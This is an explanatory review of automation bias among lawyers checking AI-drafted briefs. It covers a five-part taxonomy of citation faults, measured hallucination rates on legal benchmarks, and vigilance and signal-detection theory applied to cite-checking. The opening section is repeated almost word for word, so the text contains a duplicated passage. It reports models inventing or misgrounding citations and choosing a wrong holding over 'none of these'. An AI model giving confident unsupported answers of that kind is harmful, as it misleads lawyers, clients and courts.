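# Automation bias and verification fatigue among lawyers reviewing AI drafts

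## What a lawyer checks in an AI draft, and how the check can fail

Many lawyers now write with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. An AI draft is a brief, memo, contract or summary that a model writes, wholly or in part, and a person then checks. The best-known weakness of these drafts is hallucination, in which the model states something false or unsupported as fact. The most notorious example is a court decision that does not exist. Lawyers have been publicly warned about this since 2023, when a New York federal court sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over invented cases, yet false citations still get past people who had strong reasons to look for them. One possible explanation is automation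 bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants instead of checking it oneself. Judging that explanation requires knowing what the checking involves.

### One paragraph of a brief

In May 2025 a defence lawyer in a Pennsylvania federal case filed a brief that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (2007). According to the brief, the Pennsylvania Superior Court had emphasised in that case that a defamation plaintiff must show the precise defamatory content of a statement and where it came from.

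Someone reviewing that paragraph first has to check whether a case called *Blackwell v. Eskin* exists and whether the reporter citation (volume 916 of the Atlantic Reporter, second series, page 1123) leads to it. The reviewer then has to check whether the passage is on pages 1128–29, the "pincite", and whether any words in quotation marks are the court's own. The last check is whether the decision supports the point. *Blackwell v. Eskin* is a real case, so a reviewer who checked only that it exists would have accepted the citation. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that the opinion contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint.

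In what lawyers call a cite-check, the reviewer compares each citation, quotation and description of an authority with the authority itself. Liu and colleagues used court filings to build a taxonomy of five faults, which correspond closely to the questions a reviewer asks. The examples below are theirs. Some come from filings or model output, and others are passages they altered in genuine briefs.

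| Fault | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | Database lookup |
| Case name mismatch | *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348; that page belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* | Database lookup |
| Incorrect pincite | 830 F.3d at 511, where the passage is at 514 | The opinion, with its official page numbers |
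| Verbatim misquote | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" | The opinion, word for word |
| Content misrepresentation | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, above | The opinion, read for what it decides |

According to *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by the same authors, a lookup is enough to detect the first two faults, but detecting the other three requires access to the opinion. The last column is based on this distinction. Even with access, a lawyer may be unable to check the pincite, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A single citation can also have several faults at once.

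Content misrepresentation, which other writers call misgrounded citation, means citing a real authority for a statement it does not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 933 (42%) included this error. The tracker contains only errors that someone noticed, and an invented case is much easier to notice than a misread one, so if anything I expect 42% to be too low.

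## What a lawyer checks in an AI draft, and how the check can fail

Many lawyers now write with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in the year to 2025. An AI draft is a brief, memo, contract or summary that a model writes, wholly or in part, and a person then checks. Its best-known weakness is hallucination, in which the model states something false or unsupported as fact, such as a court decision that does not exist. Lawyers have had public warning of this since 2023, when a New York federal court sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over invented cases, yet false citations still get past people who had good reason to look for them. One possible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust a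 machine's output more than the evidence warrants instead of checking it oneself. Judging that explanation requires knowing what the checking involves.

### One paragraph of a brief

In May 2025 a defence lawyer in a Pennsylvania federal case filed a brief with a paragraph on defamation. According to the paragraph, the Pennsylvania Superior Court had emphasised in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (2007), that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory content of a statement and where it came from.

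Someone reviewing that paragraph must first check whether a case called *Blackwell v. Eskin* exists. The reviewer must then check whether the reporter citation (volume 916 of the Atlantic Reporter, second series, page 1123) leads to that case, and whether pages 1128–29, the "pincite", contain the passage. If the paragraph includes a quotation, the reviewer must also check whether the quoted words are the court's own. The last check is whether the decision supports the point. *Blackwell v. Eskin* is a real case, so a reviewer who stopped at the first check would have accepted the citation. But the opinion contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?*.

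In what lawyers call a cite-check, the reviewer compares each citation, quotation and description of an authority with the authority itself. Liu and colleagues built a taxonomy of five faults from court filings, and it closely matches the questions a reviewer asks. The examples below are theirs, and come from filings, model output and genuine briefs that they altered.

| Fault | Example | What exposes it |
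|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | Database lookup |
| Case name mismatch | *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348; that page belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* | Database lookup |
| Incorrect pincite | 830 F.3d at 511, where the original brief had 514 | The opinion, with its official page numbers |
| Verbatim misquote | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" | The opinion, word for word |
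| Content misrepresentation | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, above | The opinion, read for what it decides |

The last column is based on a blog post by the same authors, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* It explains that a lookup is enough to detect the first two faults, while detecting the other three requires access to the opinion. Even with the opinion, a lawyer may be unable to check the pincite, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A citation can also have several faults at once.

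Content misrepresentation produces a misgrounded citation, which is a real authority cited for a statement it does not support. Such citations are common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which (42%) included one. If anything, 42% is probably too low, because the tracker includes only errors that someone noticed, and an invented case is much easier to notice than a misread one.

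The appellate lawyer Jeffrey Ehrlich finds false quotations even harder to catch. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents* (2026), he describes one that he nearly filed. His brief cited the same case three times. He had verified the citation and the discussion of the holding, but the third mention summed up the case in a sentence in quotation marks. The sentence was an accurate paraphrase, but the court had never written it. Ehrlich already considered the case verified, and he caught the false quotation only because he decided to check it just before handing over the brief for filing.

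Ehrlich explains that when a lawyer finds a case, reads it and copies out a passage, the copying verifies the quotation, and later proofreading only has to catch slips. With an AI draft, nobody has done that first step, but the page looks the same. He therefore separates recognition-based proofreading, which looks for things that seem wrong, from verification-based proofreading, which checks every citation against its source. Careful reading can't replace verification, because a hallucinated quotation is in the court's register and says roughly what the court held. This is one practitioner's account of his own habits, but it fits the taxonomy, in which three of the five faults can be found only by opening the opinion.

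Ehrlich also warns of "factual drift", where a model rewriting a draft changes a date, a dollar amount, a witness's occupation or even which party is the plaintiff. A cite-check of the legal authorities will not find these changes, but a comparison with the previous draft will.

### What the draft leaves out

Everything so far is wrong content, something false that is in the draft. Missing content is something the draft needs and does not have, such as a controlling decision that goes the other way or a material fact. (Williams calls the two "errors of commission" and "errors of omission", but research on automation uses almost the same names for the mistakes of the human reviewer, so the plainer terms are safer.)

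A specialist who already knows the controlling case will notice if an AI draft omits it, but this knowledge helps least in unfamiliar areas, where lawyers are most tempted to use AI. Williams overstates the problem slightly by arguing that review of the output cannot find missing content even in principle. The argument is that nothing in the draft points to what is absent, so a lawyer can discover it only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to save. Williams cites a New York judge who identified one such omission, the neglect of controlling Appellate Division authority, as a major problem with AI-generated filings.

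The way a lawyer phrases a request can leave a gap in the research. If the lawyer asks for a case that stands for proposition X, the tool supplies one, the lawyer confirms that it does stand for X, and the research stops without contrary authority ever coming up, as Ehrlich notes. Even a perfect cite-check may not reveal the omission, because every citation in the brief may be correct.

### How often current tools err

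In the longest series of measurements, Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models, each the free default at its time. They checked more than 8,000 case citations against CourtListener, a free archive of opinions, and Westlaw, the commercial database. The GPT-3.5 models of 2023 invented or misnamed about 25% of the cases they cited. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At that rate, a brief with twenty citations contains 1.3 false ones on average.

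The count includes only cases that do not exist or whose name and citation disagree, so it understates total errors by leaving out misquotes and misgrounded citations. But the researchers modelled their prompts on filings that had already got someone into trouble, which may make the rate higher than in everyday drafting. They also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited over 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o.

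GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the strongest models of late 2026 rarely invent a source, at least when citing Thai statutes, the one area with a good recent count. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) had 33 models answer, from memory, questions taken from Thai court decisions, and checked every statute section they cited against the Thai statute book. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 sections, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2% of theirs. The worst of the open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53%.

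The sections behind those zeros exist, but they are often not the ones that decided the case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also scored the overlap between the sections a model cited and those the court relied on, where 1 is a perfect match. The proprietary models scored only 0.26 to 0.60 from memory and 0.46 to 0.66 with a search tool. Some of the extra citations were harmless, since related law can also be relevant. American case law also has a vastly larger set of possible citations than Thai statutes. *LegalCiteBench*, published in May 2026, tested whether 21 models could recover case citations without search, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. On the retrieval tasks, nearly all of them usually gave a concrete wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The two results do not contradict each other, because *LegalCiteBench* requires one particular citation, which is much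 harder than naming some real authority.

A model that can search for cases is less likely to invent one, and the errors that remain are more often omissions. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys wrote 413 questions about US law and listed the elements that a correct answer to each must contain. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered the questions using web search and case-law search. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points but got every element right, with valid sources, on only 42.9% of questions. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers lacked at least one of the most heavily weighted elements, such as the central legal conclusion. A further 4.3% contained every required element but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the cited authority.

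By 5 November 2026, the top score on the live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had risen to 55.77%, by Gemini 4 Carbon. The score does not measure how often models hallucinate, because an answer can fail for omitting one statute even if everything in it is true. Such an omission may be worse for the reviewer than a false statement because, as Vals AI notes, a partly correct answer can seem sound while omitting a critical point.

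Demir tested what models do when the right authority is not in front of them. The test used excerpts from court opinions in which a model must pick the holding of the cited case from a list. Demir removed the right holding from 1,670 of them and added the option "none of these". Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those items. Most of the six were cheap models on a low reasoning setting, so the range is weak evidence about the best systems. But the test does show one way in which misgrounded citations arise, with a model giving the nearest available case instead of answering that there is none.

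The evidence on the research products that law firms buy is old. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. People still quote this figure constantly, but it describes the products of 2024, so LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with it. The same article notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT on 200 research questions. The AI products equalled or beat lawyers on accuracy (LawSites, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025), but the test did not include the market leaders (Legal IT Insider,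 *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*). There appears to be no newer independent error rate for the Westlaw and Lexis tools.

These percentages aren't directly comparable because they count different faults, and even a single definition gives unstable results. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) kept the model's text and the definition of a hallucination fixed and changed only the database used to check the citations. The measured hallucination rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%. When a citation is missing from a database, it may be invented or the database may be incomplete, and a reviewer who relies on lookups faces the same ambiguity.

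### What the rules ask, and what would show that review works

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to maintain a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output. The amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may do less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted 22 NYCRR Part 161, effective 1 June, which contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. If a judge adopts it, anyone filing an AI-assisted document must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material", and by signing it they certify that they did this review.

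Williams, who sets out both texts, objects that certification shows that a review happened but not that it was effective. The New York rule also specifically addresses invented material, which a lawyer can catch by looking up the citation. It does not mention real cases that fail to support the point they are cited for, or controlling cases that the draft omits.

Whether review works can be measured. Researchers who study how people use automation define appropriate reliance as accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, and over-reliance as accepting incorrect output. Williams reduces appropriate reliance to two rates for a given tool and task: how often the reviewer accepts correct output, and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output, which is the detection rate.

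Judging a reviewer requires both the detection rate, which is the share of false citations caught, and the share of sound citations wrongly rejected, because overall accuracy hides missed errors. Suppose a set of drafts has 100 citations and seven are false, roughly the GPT-5.1 rate. A reviewer who approves everything unread judges 93 citations correctly but has a detection rate of zero. A reviewer who strikes out everything has a detection rate of 100% but also rejects all 93 sound citations and saves no work.

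The detection rate also affects how many false citations reach the court. If a brief has *n* citations, a share *e* of them false, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the false ones, then on average *n* × *e* × (1 − *d*) false citations remain. With twenty citations, the 6.57% error rate and a hypothetical detection rate of 80%, an average of 0.26 false citations remain per brief, or about one in every four briefs. Tests of models measure *e* but not *d*, and Williams complains that existing studies of legal AI don't measure *d*. The formula doesn't apply to missing content, because there is no list of absent authorities to count.

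### Why a reviewer might miss an error

A false citation in a filed brief proves that the check failed, but not how. The reviewer may have had no time or no access to Westlaw. When the cause is how people work with machines, four terms are used to describe it, which writers on legal AI tend to conflate.

Automation bias concerns how much weight a reviewer gives the output, and it leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer follows wrong output, for example by leaving an invented quotation in the brief because it was in the draft. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem the tool did not flag, for example by never looking for contrary authority because the tool showed none. Drozdov and colleagues warn of automation bias in legal research because fluent, well-structured answers can look authoritative even when their central conclusion is wrong. They tested only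 models, so they have no findings on how readers respond to such answers.

Automation complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually because it has been reliable. A lawyer who found nothing wrong in the last ten drafts and now opens only one in five of the cited cases may be complacent. Some sampling is sensible, so judging whether the lawyer is complacent requires knowing how often the tool errs and how much harm an error would do. In practice, complacency and automation bias overlap, because a lawyer who overrates the draft will probably also open fewer cases.

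Vigilance decrement is a narrower term for the decline in detecting rare signals as a monitoring session goes on. A lawyer may open every opinion and still miss, in the third hour, an altered word they would have noticed in the first. Because the term covers only declines caused by time on task, a miss on the first citation of the morning doesn't count.

Verification fatigue is a decline in checking effort during long or repeated review, whether within one long brief or across a month of briefs. Lawyers will recognise the experience, but the term is a descriptive label with no established measure. Anyone who blames a missed citation on fatigue still has to show that the reviewer's effort fell and that a fresh reviewer would not have missed it.

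## Theory: why people who check mostly correct work miss errors

Suppose a lawyer has to check an AI draft with forty citations, and 2% of the citations in such drafts are false. This hypothetical rate lies between the lowest and the most recent rates that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT. Such drafts will contain 0.8 false citations on average, and 45% of them will contain none. The lawyer will therefore spend almost the whole review confirming correct citations.

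Psychologists have several explanations for why a lawyer reviewing mostly correct drafts misses errors. The lawyer's attention may go to other work or fade during the session. Because errors are rare, the lawyer may need stronger evidence before suspecting one. Or the lawyer may judge, perhaps correctly, that checking is not worth the effort. All of these can be true at once, but the right remedy depends on which one causes the most missed errors.

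### Attention that goes to other work

Lawyers usually check citations while also revising the argument, answering the client and assembling exhibits. Those tasks more obviously need doing than checking a citation that looks correct.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, in one model based on attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

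If that is right, the failure occurs before the lawyer makes any judgement about the citation. The lawyer looks at *Blackwell v. Eskin*, sees a case name and a page number in the expected places, and moves on without taking in anything that could reveal the error. Misses should then rise with the amount of competing work, as much for the first citation as for the fortieth. The detection rate should recover if the same lawyer has a free afternoon to check the same draft.

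The weakness of this account is that one can explain almost any miss after the fact by saying the reviewer's attention was elsewhere. Testing it requires a separate record of where attention went, such as a log of which court opinions the reviewer opened and for how long.

### Alertness that fades over a session

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. His observers spent two hours watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and still disagree about its cause.

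According to depletion theories, monitoring is hard work, and doing it continuously uses up a person's limited mental resources faster than they recover. According to mind-wandering theories, monitoring is instead so dull that the person's attention drifts to their own thoughts.

Both sides have evidence. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which performance declined more steeply on harder tasks and lack of sleep worsened the decline, as depletion would predict. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, published in April 2026, adds experiments in which performance fell more when the task required both spatial and verbal working memory than when it required only one. But Hemmerich and colleagues also cite work in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks to do, and reported more off-task thoughts as the session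 went on. In other experiments, making the task more varied or engaging improved performance, which is hard to explain if overload causes the decline.

One compromise is that both too little and too much load are harmful. One study found a decline at low and high load but not in between, though later work has not always replicated this. The compromise is also hard to disprove, because a researcher can call any load "too low" or "too high" after seeing the results.

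Another explanation, resource-control theory, holds that the supply of attentional resources stays constant and the mind wanders by default, but the control that keeps attention on the task weakens over time. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) tested the theory and found that vigilance and executive control declined together. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the two declines as relatively small and note that researchers have not tested the theory extensively.

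All these theories predict that the lawyer with forty citations is more likely to miss a false one in position 35 than in position 5, but they differ about which drafts are worst. If depletion is the cause, the lawyer should miss more errors in dense passages, which require holding a proposition in mind while reading a long opinion, and a simpler check should help. Mind-wandering should instead cause more misses in a run of routine citations for the standard of review, and a more demanding check should help.

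Neither theory transfers easily to legal work. Laboratory signals usually appear only briefly, but a false citation stays on the page. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Donald Broadbent, one of the founders of the field, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals persist. Lawyers also set their own pace and can take breaks, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that both help. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decrement occurs largely because experimenters impose the monitoring task. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found similar declines. Those jobs are still closer to watching radar than to reading a brief, so fading alertness is probably the weakest of the four explanations for errors missed in an ordinary cite-check.

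### Rare errors and the threshold for suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from engineering, explains how a reviewer can miss more errors without becoming less able or attentive.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the problem of choosing a diagnostic cutoff with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise eye pressure. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so the doctor will make some mistakes whatever cutoff they choose.

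A lawyer reading a draft is more suspicious of some citations than others. An unfamiliar case name raises suspicion, as does a holding that fits the argument a little too well. False citations tend to arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but some sound citations seem more suspicious than some false ones.

To put numbers on this, suppose that suspicion follows a bell curve for sound citations, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For false citations the curve has the same shape but a mean of *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). This distance between the two means is the reviewer's sensitivity, and a larger *d′* means less overlap. The reviewer flags every citation whose suspicion exceeds a threshold *t*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, then:

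- detection rate = Φ(*d′* − *t*)
- false-alarm rate (the share of sound citations flagged) = 1 − Φ(*t*)

Lowering *t* raises both rates, and raising *t* lowers both.

The best place for the threshold depends on how common errors are. For any level of suspicion, the likelihood ratio is how many times more often a false citation produces that level than a sound one does. If a share *p* of citations are false, the odds that a given citation is false are *p*/(1 − *p*) before anyone reads it. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after reading. When a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the reviewer should flag a citation once it is more likely to be false than sound, which happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. With the two bell curves above, this puts the threshold at:

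*t* = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*

If half the citations are false, the required likelihood ratio for a reviewer with *d′* = 2 is 1 and the threshold is 1. The reviewer catches 84% of the false citations and wrongly flags 16% of the sound ones. If only 2% are false, the required ratio is 49 and the threshold rises to 2.95. The same reviewer, reading just as carefully, catches 17% of the false citations and wrongly flags fewer than one in 500 sound ones.

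Each of the forty citations has a 2% chance of being false, and a false one has an 83% chance of getting past the reviewer. If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one false citation survives is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.83)^40, or about 49%. That chance would have been 12% if the detection rate had stayed at 84%, and 55% with no review at all, so the review achieved very little. In real drafts errors probably cluster, because a tool that fails on one obscure point of law may fail on the next. Fewer drafts would then contain any errors, but those that did would contain more of them.

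The reviewer who catches only 17% is still making the fewest mistakes possible. Keeping the threshold at 1 would catch about one more false citation in every two drafts, but it would add six false alarms per draft. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It also matters in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where targets turn up in well under 1% of cases, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

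People may also stop looking sooner when errors are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, describe the common view that searchers examine fewer items before answering "nothing here" when targets are rare. They point out that this can't directly explain misses on a continuously changing display, where searchers never decide to quit. But a lawyer checking a citation does decide when to quit, and can stop at the first helpful sentence in a thirty-page opinion, before reaching the paragraph that limits it.

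The threshold can also move during a single review. A person may overestimate how common errors are at first, then flag less often to match the rate they find, a pattern called probability matching. A lawyer who starts reading an AI draft expecting many errors and finds twenty sound citations would become less likely to flag a problem, even without being tired. According to Klein and Feltmate, an analysis of thirty published studies strongly supported this explanation for much of the decline that researchers had attributed to failing vigilance.

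Since 1963, when the two leading papers reached opposite conclusions, researchers have argued about whether long sessions reduce sensitivity or only make the threshold stricter. A 1995 meta-analysis found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions, but Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss was an artefact. In many vigilance experiments, people make almost no false alarms even at the start. When their threshold becomes stricter, detections fall but false alarms can hardly fall any further, so the standard formulas show a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact exists but think it goes too far to conclude that sensitivity never drops. They also stress that an observer may stop looking for a while, which is neither a stricter threshold nor lower sensitivity.

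### What the cost of a miss changes

The assumption that both errors are equally serious is wrong for lawyers. A lawyer who flags a sound citation usually loses a few minutes looking it up, but one who misses a false citation may be sanctioned and damage the case. *Combining the unequal variance signal detection model with the health belief model* (2025) gives the general formula, which multiplies (1 − *p*)/*p* by a ratio. The numerator is the benefit of accepting a sound item plus the loss from a false alarm, and the denominator is the benefit of catching a bad item plus the loss from a miss.

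If missing an error is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, the likelihood ratio required to flag a citation at a 2% error rate falls from 49 to 4.9, and the detection rate rises from 17% to 58%. If it is 49 times as bad, the difference exactly offsets the rarity of errors, and the required ratio falls to 1. A lawyer who thinks missing a bad citation is about fifty times worse than a wasted lookup should therefore be as suspicious of a tool that is wrong 2% of the time as a reviewer who weighs both mistakes equally would be of one that is wrong half the time.

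People probably do not adjust this far. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, report that people do not easily adapt their thresholds to the payoffs experimenters set. Higher sanctions might therefore shift lawyers' thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough.

### A warning and an opened source do different things

A warning that AI tools invent cases gives the reviewer no new evidence about any particular citation. It can make the reviewer believe that errors are more common or more serious, and either belief lowers the threshold for doubting a citation. The reviewer then catches more false citations but also doubts more sound ones. In a medical example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who starts acting on a 2% chance of breast cancer instead of a 5% chance might find 15 more of every 100 cancers, but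 would also raise false alarms for 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

Reading the cited opinion raises *d′*, because the opinion contains evidence that the draft does not. The table compares the two kinds of change for the forty-citation draft. The value *d′* = 4 for a reviewer who reads the opinions is assumed for illustration, and the other figures follow from the formulas above.

| Reviewer, with 2% of citations false | Detection rate | Sound citations flagged per draft | Chance a false citation survives |
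|---|---|---|---|
| Does not review | 0% | 0 | 55% |
| Reads the draft only (*d′* = 2), equal costs | 17% | 0.06 | 49% |
| Reads the draft only, a miss 10 times as costly | 58% | 1.4 | 29% |
| Reads the draft only, a miss 49 times as costly | 84% | 6.2 | 12% |
| Reads the opinions too (*d′* = 4), equal costs | 85% | 0.06 | 11% |

The last two reviewers catch almost the same share of errors. The one who relies on suspicion also flags six sound citations per draft, while the one who reads the opinions flags hardly any but has to open all forty.

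For some faults, lowering the threshold achieves nothing useful. The false quotation that Ehrlich nearly filed gave a reader almost no sign of the error, so *d′* for that fault was close to zero. At *d′* = 0 the two bell curves coincide, and however stern the warning, a reviewer will flag false and genuine quotations at the same rate, such as 30% of each.

The effect on *d′* also depends on the type of source check. Confirming in a database that *Blackwell v. Eskin* exists raises *d′* for invented cases but not for misgrounded citations. A warning can raise *d′* indirectly if it leads the lawyer to read opinions they would otherwise have skipped. If an experiment records only how many errors people caught, researchers can't tell whether a warning made them more suspicious or led them to check the sources.

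### When skipping a check is rational

People searching for something must decide when to stop. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* (2019) gives the example of someone looking for lost car keys, who must weigh the time saved by moving on to the next room against the risk of leaving the keys behind. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a related theory, the opportunity-cost model, in which people continually compare the value of continuing a task with the value of doing something else, often without being aware of it.

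For one citation, the comparison is simple. Opening the source is worthwhile if:

chance the citation is false × chance the check reveals it × loss if it gets through > cost of the check

Suppose that reading a cited opinion costs $60 of a lawyer's time and always reveals a false citation, and that 2% of citations are false. The check pays for itself if a false citation left in the draft costs more than $3,000 on average. If courts and opponents notice only one false citation in ten, a lawyer who worries only about being caught would need to expect a penalty above $30,000 if caught before checking made financial sense. These figures are invented, but they show how skipping the check can be rational for the individual when errors are rare and penalties unlikely.

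Such a lawyer is not necessarily biased, because they may have the error rate right. A lawyer who knows that 2% of the citations are false and gambles on not being caught has a conflict of interest with the client, and may be breaching a professional duty, but has not misjudged the machine. Complacency is harder to rule out because it depends on whose losses count. The checking is adequate if only the lawyer's own penalties count, but insufficient if losses to the client and the court count too.

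Skipping checks becomes a bias when the lawyer underestimates the risk of error, and a run of good results can easily cause that. At an error rate of 2%, ten citations in a row will all be sound 82% of the time. At 1%, they will be sound 90% of the time. Ten sound citations are therefore almost no evidence that a tool has the lower rate, and a lawyer who stops checking because of them is trusting the output too much. Lawyers who don't open the sources also rarely learn about the errors in them, so they continue to see the tool as accurate. They may also mistake smooth prose for evidence of accuracy, which would lower their estimate of the risk without any checking.

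Telling lawyers the measured error rate of their tool is one way to find out whether they skip checks because they underestimate the risk or because they have decided that checking is not worth the effort. If they then check more, they had probably underestimated the risk, and information is part of the remedy. If they already knew the rate and still skip checks, better information will not help, and the remedy has to make checking easier or increase the loss they can expect from skipping it.

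### Predictions that would separate the accounts

Experimenters could give lawyers the same forty citations and change one condition at a time. If competing work is the main cause of misses, adding a second task should increase them from the first citation onward, and logs should show fewer or shorter visits to the sources. If alertness is fading, misses should become more common later in the list and fall after a break. The citations would have to be in random order, because briefs often put their most important authorities first. Making each check more demanding would help distinguish depletion from mind-wandering, since misses should then rise faster through the list if lawyers are running out of mental resources and more slowly if they are bored.

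With *d′* = 2 and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the threshold account predicts that raising the share of false citations from 2% to 20% will raise the detection rate from 17% to 62%. It also predicts that false alarms will rise from 0.2% to 4.5% of sound citations. Distraction alone gives no reason to expect reviewers to doubt more sound citations when false ones become more common.

Researchers need to count false alarms to tell a loss of sensitivity from a stricter threshold. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that the first lowers detections and raises false alarms, while the second lowers both. Not looking at all also lowers both, so researchers still need the logs to distinguish it from a stricter threshold. They also need enough false alarms to count, which Thomson and colleagues got by including decoys that resembled the targets. A legal study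 could include real cases with odd names, or accurate quotations that sound too good to be true.

If lawyers weigh the effort of checking against the loss from a missed error, they would likely open more sources when links go directly to the cited page, even if the draft looks no more suspicious and the error rate is the same. They would also likely check the controlling authority for the main argument before the fourth case in a string citation, because a mistake about the controlling authority would do more harm.

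## Experiments on people monitoring machines in aviation, security and medicine

In most of the experiments behind these accounts, people looked at instruments, luggage-style images or mammograms. Some of the effects are large, and other researchers have reproduced several of them. Whether they apply to a lawyer reading a brief depends on exactly what the participants had to do.

### Mackworth's clock

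In Mackworth's clock test, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour. Many later experiments confirmed the decline, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews published by the US National Academies. At least half of the loss usually occurs within 15 minutes. Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline by interrupting the task with a telephone call or a half-hour break, or by telling people how well they were doing. Klein and Feltmate note that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

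The decline appears less consistently when the task is complicated. The tank-crew chapter describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, people watched three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. The chapter calls this conflict perplexing and does not resolve it.

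### Automation that is always equally reliable

Unlike Mackworth's observers, the 24 adults in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had a computer to help them. In a simulated cockpit, they kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand, while the computer monitored four meters for malfunctions and corrected those it detected. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The experimenters had told all the participants that the computer was not completely reliable.

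Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For the constant group, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the alternating group, it switched between 14 and 9. Both groups detected the computer's failures about equally well in the first block, but the alternating group did significantly better from the second block on. After the fourth block it was catching more than 80% of the failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

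Within the constant group, people whose computer caught 9 malfunctions did not catch a significantly larger share of its failures than people whose computer caught 14. If people were weighing the effort of checking against the risk, those with the worse computer should have checked more and caught a larger share. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest difference.

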